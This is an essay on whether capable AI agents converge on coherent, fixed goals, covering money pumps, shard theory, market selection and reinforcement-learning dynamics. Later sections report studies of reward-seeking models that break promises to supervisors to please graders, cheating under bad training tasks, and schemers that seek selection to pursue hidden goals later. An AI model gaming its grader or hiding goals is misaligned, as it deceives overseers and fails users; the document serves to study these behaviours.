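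Comparing gambles one outcome at a time can also make a worse gamble seem acceptable. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, and a dollar is then added to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the contents of the two boxes are unranked, so an agent might consider the right-hand box acceptable. Yet the left-hand box offers the same chances of the same prizes, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer the better chances in cases like this. If they are right, remembering declined options isn't enough to make an agent with gaps in its preferences efficient.

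The deals that Wentworth and Lorell describe can also fail. Contracts cost money to write, and people with private information sometimes can't agree on a trade that would benefit them both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that members who expect different offers may not find terms that suit everyone, although their disagreement might let them make bets instead. Some choices are also irreversible, as another commenter noted, and a later trade can't compensate a member who has died.

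### The price of full coherence

Even an agent with no gaps in its preferences may be unable to work out what its utility function recommends. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who values road networks that let a salesperson visit every town for less than a certain cost. With 20 towns, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and checking them all at a billion a second would take almost two years. With 25 towns, it would take about ten million years. Better methods can handle much larger networks, but no known method is fast in every case.

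Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that makes the problem more general. An agent can calculate coherent choices reasonably quickly for some simple types of utility function, but not for a large class of others. In those harder cases, it can approximate its utility function and sometimes violate the axioms, or it can satisfy the axioms perfectly by maximising something simpler and give up even approximate success at its original goal. For example, a delivery firm that always visits towns in alphabetical order makes consistent choices but wastes a lot of fuel.

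Bales similarly argues in his 2023 paper that an agent can make maximisation manageable by describing the world in less detail, but it then misses distinctions that may matter. More intelligence doesn't obviously solve this, because an agent that notices more has more preferences to keep consistent. He also mentions evidence that many animals roughly satisfy the axioms that people break.

He also points out that company boards face fierce competition and yet decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three projects Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting, presumably because circular preferences rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits. Requiring unanimity would prevent circular preferences, but it would leave some options unranked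 against each other, and a single director could block almost anything.

Bales still finds it plausible that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push advanced AI towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. This is a much weaker claim than that advanced AI will maximise expected utility in every situation.

### What both sides accept

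Neither side defends circular preferences. Petersen's rule excludes any circle that contains a strict preference, and an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they contain no such circle. An efficient agent's preferences must therefore be compatible with at least one full ranking, even if the agent never adopts it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many decision theorists require only this.

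Both sides also accept that an agent can miss gains if it judges each trade separately instead of planning ahead. Wentworth and Lorell would solve this by completing the agent's preferences, while Thornley and Petersen would have it choose between whole plans. Thornley's solution works only if the agent keeps to its plan or remembers what it gave up. Suppose a museum director swaps the egg for the album, and her successor, who doesn't know the museum ever had the egg, trades the album and a dollar to get it. Both directors acted reasonably and had the same preferences, but the museum has lost a dollar. An agent that can't rank all its options needs more continuity to avoid such losses than one that can.

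## The case that capable agents follow many context-dependent drives

The owner of the egg and the album applies one set of preferences to every choice, even though that set has gaps. Some researchers think capable agents are less unified than this. In their view, an agent has many drives that matter in different situations, with no single goal above them all.

The blogger nostalgebraist started a long debate about this with *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. According to nostalgebraist, people who write about AI risk usually imagine that such a system has a "wrapper", an outermost layer that contains one final goal and controls when the system uses abilities such as playing chess, writing proofs or working out what people are thinking. In this picture, nothing the system learns by using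 those abilities can change the goal.

The wrapper doesn't supply the abilities, though. An AI that wants paperclips might play chess for prize money, but it would choose its moves using its skill at chess, not its desire for paperclips. That skill would also be useful to an AI that wanted something else, or wanted different things on different days. People can plan how a chess move could help them win a tournament, collect prize money, hire a car and drive to buy milk, even though their goals often change and they often welcome the change. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a wrapper, so nostalgebraist asked why a capable AI would need one.

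One commenter answered that people do have fixed goals if we describe them broadly enough. A nine-year-old boy may have no interest in girls and a great deal five years later, but his utility function has stayed the same if it includes the process that changes his tastes. A goal described this broadly fits any behaviour, just as Shah's construction makes any behaviour count as coherent. It also no longer supports the worrying prediction that agents will protect their current goals from change, since the boy does nothing to protect his indifference.

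### Values that depend on the situation

The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner have a theory of where such changeable values come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or telling a joke. If this happens often enough, it creates a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. A friendship shard may have a strong effect at a party but none when someone is doing their taxes. The theory treats AI training as similar to human learning within a lifetime. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope about whether superhuman AI would be a ruthless optimiser or a mishmash of such desires.

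An agent with many drives can still have one utility function if the drives' weights stay fixed. According to shard theory, the weights change with context, which can cost the agent money. Suppose a woman, while at her office, agrees to work on Friday evening for £20 instead of seeing a friend. On Thursday she runs into the friend and pays a colleague £100 to take the shift. She ends up with the free evening she started with and £80 less.

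Turner doesn't deny that people can learn from such losses. In a remark quoted in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), he calls utility a measuring stick that is useful in certain situations, because it stops an agent's drives from wasting shared resources. The woman could settle on a price for her Friday evenings without measuring everything she cares about on one scale. One reply to the essay added that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice, but won't want to become utility maximisers in every situation, because that would mean rewriting themselves in ways that go against their existing values.

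The pseudonymous essayist DragonGod uses "strong coherence" to mean that a system's decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single, unchanging utility function. This is stricter than satisfying the expected-utility axioms at one moment. DragonGod doubts that real intelligent systems are like this, and points out that evolution selected mammals only for passing on their genes, yet they ended up with fear, playfulness, friendship and love, which they value for their own sake. DragonGod asks believers in strong coherence to show which environments or training objectives select for it, and how strongly. DragonGod also asks for examples of systems that become more coherent with longer training or greater size, and suggests looking inside game-playing AIs such as AlphaStar.

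DragonGod calls all this low-confidence speculation. Mammals do show that intense selection for one result needn't produce a mind that pursues that result. But mammal species inherited much of their psychology from common ancestors, so they are closer to a single experiment than to thousands of independent ones.

One critic replied that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, already pursues victory without getting distracted. That hardly meets the request for a rich environment, since AlphaZero deals only with a game board. A better reply is that somebody could deliberately build a fixed-goal agent by having a capable system propose plans and always carrying out the one that scores highest on a fixed rule. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent agent of this kind for the real world. People can create sophisticated AI only through search processes such as training, which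 in DragonGod's view don't produce utility maximisers. The critic thought this might change within a few years, and that AIs with changeable values could then build the fixed-goal ones. DragonGod's evidence about how minds develop doesn't rule that out, because it has little bearing on what those minds might build.

### Learning about oneself and learning about the world

Another argument against expecting one fixed goal is that agents have limited time and computing power, so effort they put into becoming more capable is unavailable for unifying their desires. People who want to become more capable take courses, earn money and make powerful friends, which mostly requires learning about the world. To understand and unify their desires, people take long walks, think about what they have wanted over the years, or try new things to see whether they like them. Becoming coherent in this sense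 requires them to learn about and change themselves.

Suppose conflicts between an agent's drives waste 10% of its working time, and 100 hours of self-examination would end them. If the agent has T hours left, it will do 0.9T hours of useful work without the self-examination and T − 100 with it. The self-examination therefore pays only if T is more than 1,000. Even then, the agent may have something better to do. If 100 hours of study would make it 20% more productive, studying instead would yield the equivalent of

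0.9 × 1.2 × (T − 100) = 1.08(T − 100)

hours, which is more than T − 100 however long the agent has left. But if the agent already knows most of what is useful, and 100 more hours of study would add only 5%, the result falls to 0.945(T − 100) and self-examination is the better choice.

The argument therefore gives agents a reason to delay becoming coherent, but not indefinitely. An agent with a long future and little left to learn has the most to gain from removing conflicts among its drives. One commenter similarly suggested that agents with unlimited ambitions may do best to become coherent early for the sake of later gains.

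But self-examination may take far more than 100 hours. Children and language models both learn from many examples and rewards before they can reflect, and they end up with a tangle of habits that neither they nor anyone else can easily interpret. Some people spend their whole lives looking for inner unity and accomplish little else.

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in these debates, replied that agents must act coherently to complete tasks, even if their minds needn't be coherent. A long and complicated task requires many actions in many fields, all serving the same end, and AI companies are trying hard to build systems that can do such tasks. Another commenter pointed out that someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers pursues a single goal for twenty minutes, however tangled the rest of their mind is.

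These replies show that a capable agent must be able to keep a goal for the length of a task, but not that it must keep the same goal afterwards. A builder can work single-mindedly on a house for a year and then do the same on a school for somebody else. A sceptic argued that language models are similar, since they try to complete the instruction they have but don't look for more tasks. Another researcher disagreed, citing experiments in which models seemed to act on preferences that extended beyond their current task.

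### Do unstable goals become stable?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, answered nostalgebraist by describing how a fixed goal might develop. An AI's goals may start out unstable, but training or the AI's own changes to itself could make them steadier. He suggested this would tend to happen because steadier optimisation steers the future more powerfully. The AI wouldn't need a stable goal to begin with, since its successive selves could all agree that stability was best, even if they disagreed about whose goal to keep.

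He compares an unstable agent to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things, so human-Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both might prefer to a struggle where one keeps turning a switch on and the other keeps turning it off.

In response, nostalgebraist questioned whether steadier optimisers do better. Unchecked optimisers tend to make extreme choices that look good by their own measure and terrible by almost any other. Engineers who train AI models inspect the result of the first run, change the data or the target, and try again. Similarly, people design governments with checks on power rather than searching for a very good dictator. An AI with unstable goals might notice the same danger and refuse to turn itself into a maximiser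 that could end up pursuing the wrong goal.

This weakens the case that a sensible agent would choose to become a maximiser, but it doesn't show that a maximiser would be weak, because an optimiser that horrifies its maker can still have a powerful influence on the future. The refusal may also be temporary. Another commenter asked whether the AI would still refuse if it had plenty of time and a guarantee that the new agent would share its values.

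Bensinger's argument goes further than the usual case for goal preservation. As nostalgebraist had pointed out, that case explains why an agent with a wrapper would protect its goal, but not how it got the wrapper. Alice starts without one, so her story is about how stability arises. But the argument works only because human-Alice cares about what happens when she isn't in charge. She wants her neighbours to be safe every night of the month, including the nights when she would like to eat them. Many drives don't extend to times when they aren't active. A chess player may desperately want to win this afternoon's game without wanting to make her future self play chess forever.

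A few drives with long-term goals might be enough to shape a mind's long-term behaviour. Ruthenis argued that they will, because they will plan to control the short-sighted drives and can bargain with one another. A sceptic replied that experience may shape a mind more than its own plans do. An environment that rewards only quick results will keep strengthening the short-sighted drives.

Like Strotz's planner, the far-sighted part also needs a commitment that its successors won't break. An AI that can rewrite itself could make a much stronger commitment, since it could remove the later wish to break it. Bensinger's argument therefore gives reason to expect stability in agents that have some far-reaching aim and the means to change themselves, but it doesn't show that every capable agent will have both.

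Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* proposes another route that doesn't depend on the agent wanting stability. Training repeatedly adjusts a system wherever it falls short of the training objective. In effect, it searches for a mind that needs no more adjustment, such as one that already aims at the objective. Ruthenis accepts that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, and that the process might stop halfway, as it did in humans. This could happen if a collection of habits scored perfectly on everything in training, leaving nothing to correct.

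### Coordination relative to what is possible, and in total

People in this debate often mean different things by coherence. The confusion became plain after Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goals or by acting without any consistent goal. One commenter proposed separating "relative coherence" (how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements) from "absolute coherence" (how much the agent can coordinate at all). Neither requires the agent to satisfy the expected-utility axioms.

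The commenter's example was Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable. Suppose a start-up with ten employees gets as much useful work done as nine perfectly coordinated people would, while a company with 10,000 employees does the work of 4,000 because its teams duplicate or undo much of what the others do. The start-up achieves 90% of its potential and the company 40%, but the company accomplishes over 400 times as much.

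Learning can have the same effect on one person. A student who skims a mathematics textbook may learn to solve its problems without seeing how the new theorems relate to what she already knew. She gets better at mathematics, but her knowledge becomes less connected. Another commenter noted that this is milder than working against oneself. The student misses chances to combine her ideas, whereas someone who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment undoes their own work.

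Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, had drawn a similar distinction in *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022). Counting down measures coherence by starting from a perfectly efficient agent and subtracting for waste, internal conflict and missed opportunities. Counting up starts from a rock and adds for skills and ways of combining them. For example, a construction crew can dig trenches, pour concrete and put up a frame for months before there is anything to live in, but these actions together produce a house.

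The parts of an agent can avoid conflict without fitting together. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, the philosophers Risberg and Fogal (2025) make a related point about attitudes such as beliefs and intentions. They reject the common assumption that attitudes are coherent whenever they aren't incoherent, because unrelated attitudes would then count as coherent, just like attitudes that fit together.

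Money pumps and the hospital's badly divided budget show a lack of relative coordination, but an agent's share of the world's resources depends more on how much it can coordinate in total. If two companies have the same staff and equipment, the better-coordinated one should win, so Christiano's emphasis on internal coherence is most plausible for rivals of similar size and much less plausible for the start-up and the company. An AI with conflicting drives could likewise overpower a more unified but less intelligent opponent.

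Benson-Tilsen expects the two kinds of coherence to converge eventually. A mind that can do extremely difficult things must have good methods for combining its skills, and those methods will probably keep working and waste less and less. But new abilities also bring new parts to coordinate, just as a start-up of 10 people has 45 pairs of employees who could get in each other's way and a company of 10,000 has about 50 million.

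## Whether selection favours coherent agents

A company whose teams keep undoing each other's work may never reform itself, but it can lose its customers to a company that wastes less. If this happens often enough, coherent agents will end up with most of the resources, even if no agent tried to become coherent. This requires only a selection process that keeps and multiplies whatever scores well on some test. Markets select by wealth, biological evolution by offspring and AI training by reward.

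Some alignment researchers are looking for "selection theorems", which show what kinds of agent a selection process will favour across a broad range of environments. They hope to learn what form an agent's goals and beliefs will take, and whether a single utility function could describe those goals. A money-pump argument can serve as a selection theorem if we also assume that something removes agents that waste resources. Many of these theorems suggest that selection favours expected-utility maximisers, but they rely on assumptions about the environment, such as that it contains something like money, which agents want only for what it buys.

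### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

The economist Armen Alchian made an early version of the argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He doubted that managers could deliberately maximise profit, because they can't foresee what each decision will earn. He compared firms to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without assuming that any driver planned a route. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic moves there too, although no driver has changed course.

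Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that firms behave as if they maximised profit, since a firm that strayed far from doing so would probably not stay in business for long. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he had calculated the angles, though he may know no geometry.

In Alchian's version, firms need to do much less to survive. A firm stays in business by making some profit, even if it is far below the maximum, and it only has to keep up with its actual rivals. Suppose the bakery chain's feuding teams change its prices four times a year, which costs £20,000 a year at £5,000 a time. If the chain earns £15,000 a year before this expense, the feud will bankrupt it. If it earns £200,000, the feud can go on for decades, and the chain may still outgrow a better-run rival that has worse locations.

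Selection also depends on firms keeping their methods over time. If a firm changes its methods every year, it will have dropped the methods that earned a profit by the time it can use that profit to grow. Good methods spread only if the firms that use them expand or other firms copy them. So competition puts some pressure on firms to waste less, but the pressure is weak where profits are large or methods change quickly.

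### Coherent agents that go bankrupt

Avoiding waste isn't enough to survive, because some goals lead to ruin however consistently an agent pursues them. Suppose a gambler can bet any share of their wealth at even odds, as often as they like, and knows that they have a 60% chance of winning each bet. If they stake a share f every time, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the proportion of wins settles near 60%, so the logarithm of their wealth grows per bet by about

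g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

This is highest at f = 0.2. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, derived the general rule in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), and investors now call it the Kelly criterion. A higher stake raises the expected amount of money but can lower the rate at which wealth grows in the long run:

| Share staked | Growth of expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
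|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Bankruptcy |

A gambler who wants to maximise expected wealth should therefore stake everything on every bet. After ten bets, their expected wealth is 6.2 times what they started with, compared with 1.5 times for someone who follows Kelly's rule. But the gambler has a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing, and all of the expected wealth comes from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with 1,024 times the original sum.

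Both gamblers are coherent, since one maximises expected money and the other the expected logarithm of money. The bankrupt gambler made no mistake by their own standards, because to them the small chance of a fortune outweighed the likely loss. Selection by wealth therefore depends on agents' goals as well as their coherence.

Kelly's result assumes that the gambler knows the odds, can keep betting indefinitely and reinvests all the winnings. Selection of this kind also acts only on preferences that affect the bets. Someone who always stakes 20% of their money but has circular preferences about three job offers will keep getting richer, unless someone charges them each time they swap one offer for another.

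### Traders who prosper from their mistakes

In a real market, traders also affect the odds they face. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this case in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal wealth and bet every day on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Ben thinks the coin is fair. They can buy claims that pay £1 on heads and claims that pay £1 on tails. Each divides their whole wealth between the two according to their own probabilities, as Kelly's rule recommends in such a market.

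Whatever the claims cost, heads multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A gambler who staked 20% of their wealth on heads at even odds would get the same multipliers. Ann therefore gains on Ben by about 2% a day, and after a year she will typically be about 1,500 times as rich as Ben.

Blume and Easley showed that if all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who follow Kelly's rule with correct beliefs end up with almost all the wealth. But if nobody follows that rule, a coherent trader with correct beliefs can lose out to one with false beliefs. In their model, whether a rule survives is only loosely related to whether economists consider it rational.

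De Long, Shleifer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs, and those in this model underestimate risk. They therefore buy more of the risky assets than well-informed investors who dislike risk equally. Because risky assets earn more on average, the noise traders can come to own most of the wealth.

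The same thing can happen to gamblers. Suppose two gamblers value a fortune of w at −1/w, which makes them more cautious than Kelly's rule requires. One knows that the chance of winning is 60%, stakes about 10% of their fortune each time and grows 1.5% richer per bet. The other wrongly believes that the chance is 69% and so stakes 20%, which happens to be the best stake for growth. After 1,000 bets, the mistaken gambler will typically be about 150 times as rich as the well-informed one. This comparison holds the odds fixed. The noise-trader model likewise assumes that the traders' purchases don't move prices, which is hard to believe once they own most of the market.

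In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni modelled traders who choose how much to save. He found that, among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions drive out the rest, whatever their attitude to risk. A cautious trader can make up for lower returns by saving more.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley showed that long-run wealth depends heavily on patience. Suppose Ann spends 5% of her wealth every day and Ben spends 2%. Ben's mistaken belief that the coin is fair costs him about 2% a day relative to Ann, but spending less gains him about 3%. In the long run he owns nearly everything while still holding that belief.

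These later theorems apply to markets where traders can insure against every event and where the total supply of goods neither disappears nor grows without limit. If some insurance is unavailable, traders with poor predictions can survive at the expense of those with better ones. The theorems also assume that every trader maximises expected utility, so they can identify which coherent traders will prosper but can't show that coherent traders would drive out incoherent ones.

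### How competition protects inconsistent people

Competition can even protect people with inconsistent preferences. The planner described earlier paid a bank £20 on day 10 to take £100 at once instead of £120 the next day. The bank could charge so much only because it had no rivals. Another bank would have paid £119 for the planner's claim to the £120, and a third might have offered £119.50. With enough banks bidding, the planner would lose little more than a day's interest.

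In *Safety in Markets* (2007), David Laibson and Leeat Yariv proved that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they began with, even if their preferences change from day to day and they are wrong about what they will want later. If a series of trades would take money from such a person, rival sellers undercut one another until the profit is gone.

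A seller with no competitors can still run the money pump, however, so money pumps should create the strongest pressure for coherence where buyers can't shop around. The theorem also doesn't rule out choices that people's earlier selves would regret. The planner might sell the claim for £119.50 on day 10 and spend all the money that evening. Someone who does this often may become poor without anyone cheating them, like Ann, who spends 5% of her wealth every day.

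### Populations that hedge their bets

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model that Brennan and Lo developed in 2011, in which agents copy themselves. In each generation, every copy either completes an assigned task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%. Copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce, and the rest disappear.

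Every copy faces the same conditions in any one generation. If all of them choose the task, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards conduct. Suppose instead that a share x chooses the task, and that each successful copy leaves m copies. The logarithm of the population then grows per generation by an average of

ln m + 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln(1 − x),

which is highest when x = 0.8. The best division matches the frequency with which the environment rewards each action. Each copy can achieve this without consulting the others by choosing the task at random with probability 0.8.

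Randomising pays only because the copies share the same luck. If the environment decided separately for each copy which action to reward, a large population would do best to choose the task every time. With m = 2, the population would grow by these factors per generation:

| Share choosing the task | Shared luck | Separate luck |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Dies out | 1.60 |
| 90% | 1.16 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 1.21 | 1.36 |
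| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The result also requires failure to be fatal. If an unsuccessful copy survived without reproducing, it would be best for every copy to choose the task, even if they all shared the same luck. Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change when rewards differ between copies or when failure doesn't eliminate them.

A copy that randomises looks irrational if we assume it wants to succeed, because it succeeds 68% of the time when it could succeed 80% of the time by always choosing the task. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture to both of the actions it mixes, because the mixture's expected utility is an average of theirs and can't exceed both. But the population as a whole resembles a Kelly gambler, since it spreads its copies across the possible outcomes and maximises the expected logarithm of its size. So selection can produce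 a population that acts coherently from members that don't seem to.

Brennan and colleagues also compare a policy that gives the task and the rule fixed weights with one that learns from experience. As the task becomes more valuable, the fixed weights eventually make an agent choose it almost every time, even in situations where people never reward it. The learning policy counts how often each action has earned a reward in each situation, and with enough experience it reaches the best possible growth. Even the best fixed weights fall short of that growth in an environment with both strict rules and trade-offs.

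This is a case where an agent does better because its priorities can change. One could say that it has a stable goal, to do whatever the environment rewards, and is learning what that is. But then its commitment to good conduct lasts only as long as the rewards for it do. Suppose an agent has seen 95 rewards for conduct and 5 for the task, and chooses each action in proportion to these counts. After 90 more rewards for the task, it will choose the task half the time. If it had started with ten times as much experience in the same proportions, this would take 900 more rewards, though it would begin to break the rule more often long before then.

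### What training multiplies

Reinforcement learning makes some of a single model's habits more common, much as selection would in a population of competing models, though it doesn't usually produce such a population. Suppose a model adds comments to 30% of its programs, and 60% of the programs with comments pass their tests, compared with 50% of those without. Among the programs that pass, 34% have comments. If each round of attempts resembled only the successful ones from the round before, about 73% of the model's programs would have comments after ten rounds.

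Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the average level of the trait z changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is the success of each individual and w̄ is the average success. For the comments, this is 0.021/0.53, or about 0.04, which accounts for the rise from 30% to 34%.

The comments needn't have helped the programs pass, since the model may write comments mainly when it has understood the problem. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a simple simulated learner whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one with a negative correlation became rarer, although neither affected the reward. A trait that the learner never displayed couldn't change. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space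 matters for AI safety* similarly argues that training can reinforce only motives that influence what a model tries.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a related equation on a larger scale, using a language model. It measures how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much reward it earned compared with the alternatives. After fitting one constant to a single training run, it predicts how much the model would improve on each component of its reward in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79. The report also predicts whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

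Equations of this kind apply equally to a verbal tic and to a consistent set of preferences. Coherence will spread in training if coherent attempts tend to earn more reward than incoherent ones, but the equations do not guarantee that they do.

Varied training might provide such an advantage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and researchers from four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for identifying the training pressures that make traits more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

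Suppose developers can run 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across several kinds of task. The model can practise a trick that works on only one kind 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. It can practise a strategy that works on every task 10,000 times in either case, so varied tasks give that strategy a much larger advantage over the narrow tricks.

One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will reward and doing that. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in how common it is at the start multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

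The argument assumes that tricks learned on one task are of little use on others, and that the general strategy succeeds almost everywhere. It isn't specific to reward-seeking, because careful reading, arithmetic and a sincere desire to do what the user intended would also help with many tasks. Varied training may give a model one widely useful aim instead of many narrow habits, but the variety alone doesn't determine which aim.

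### Models that side with their grader

Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more reward-seeking. Reward-seekers are hard to identify because a model that aims to please its grader behaves identically to one that aims to help its user whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

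The experiment used checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Each checkpoint was trained further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

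The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and the choice was often explicit in the model's written reasoning.

The documents in each set gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users wanted the same thing, and follow the grader to help them. The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, one each. In the programming tests used for this check, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

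A similar trend appeared in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with another authority's as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed little.

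All this assumes that the invented documents changed only what the models believed about other people's preferences. That assumption didn't fully hold in the honesty test, where both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, because a model may care about graders when it writes programs but ignore them in conversation.

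The finding may not hold for every model either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, but the effect didn't appear. This is only one attempt on one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

Even a strong tendency to please graders can stay confined to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated often, but it refused requests to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet as reliably as the ordinary version did. It complied only when it was told in the prompt that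 it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Training had produced a drive that depended on the situation, much as shard theory predicts, and had left the model's other values largely unchanged.

### Different motives with the same score

Redwood Research uses selection to predict what motives an AI will have after training. In its model, a motive becomes more common the more it causes behaviour that makes developers or the training process keep it. The outcome also depends on how likely each motive was to begin with. A motive can be as small as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one, so an AI can have motives without having a coherent long-term goal.

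Three kinds of AI could do equally well under such selection:

- A fitness-seeker wants high reward, or something else closely tied to being selected, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and tries to be selected so that it can pursue that goal later.
- An AI with a bundle of motives may not care about selection at all, but its many small drives together produce the behaviour that training rewards.

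Suppose three AIs write programs that pass every test. The first, a fitness-seeker, wants the high score. The second, a schemer, wants developers to release it, much like the influence-seeking patterns Christiano has warned about. The third just likes tidy brackets and dislikes error messages. If they all earn the same reward, further training won't favour any of them. Selection can then leave either a single-minded agent or a loose collection of habits, depending on which was more likely at the start.

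But small differences in reward add up. If the fitness-seeking motive succeeds 97% of the time and the bundle 95%, and each becomes more common in proportion to its success, the odds in favour of fitness-seeking rise tenfold in about 110 rounds. Varied training should make such differences more likely, because a bundle needs suitable drives for every kind of task. A fitness-seeker can apply the same aim to a new task if it can work out what the grader rewards.

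Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that fitness-seeking AIs will emerge, and treats reward-seekers as one variety among several. Developers may be able to let models with better motives earn as much reward in training. With "inoculation prompting", for example, they tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in a test. A model that wants to follow instructions can then earn the full reward without learning to disobey.

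Pleasing the grader is also a poor guide to what an AI will do once nobody is grading it. A fitness-seeker that seeks only reward would then have no particular aim, whereas a schemer could start pursuing its hidden goal. The experiments on o3 can't distinguish between the two, because both would side with the grader as long as they thought its judgement mattered.

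## Whether clear, measured goals improve the performance of people and organisations

Employers set targets and reward the people who meet them, much as AI developers do with models. Psychologists and economists have studied how this affects people for more than half a century. Many of their studies are randomised experiments, which can separate the effect of a clear goal from that of talent or luck.

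### Specific and difficult goals

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based their theory of goal setting on experiments in which people given a specific, difficult goal usually did better than people told only to "do your best" at the same task. In a 1975 field study, Latham and a colleague worked with drivers who carried logs to a mill and typically loaded their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. The researchers gave them a goal of 94%, with no extra pay, and within a few months the average load was above 90%. The study had no control group, but the change was large and lasted.

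Locke and Latham's explanation is that people told to do their best can count almost any result as their best. With a specific goal, they cannot do this, and they know where to direct their effort.

Mento, Steel and Karren cite an earlier review in which 96% of studies supported the prediction that specific, difficult goals improve performance, but that figure doesn't measure the size of the improvement. *Unique Effects of Goal Setting on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, pooled 384 comparisons with 16,523 participants and found that setting a goal improved results by 0.34 standard deviations. If results follow a normal distribution, the average person with a goal did better than about 63% of those without one. Difficult goals had an effect of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for easy and moderate ones. Earlier reviews found overall effects between 0.42 and 0.56, but some of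 them included studies that weren't experiments.

Two thirds of the comparisons used university students, and about half involved mental tasks such as completing a maze. The average follow-up was two weeks. The trials therefore provide good evidence about short-term effort, but much less about a career or a ten-year plan.

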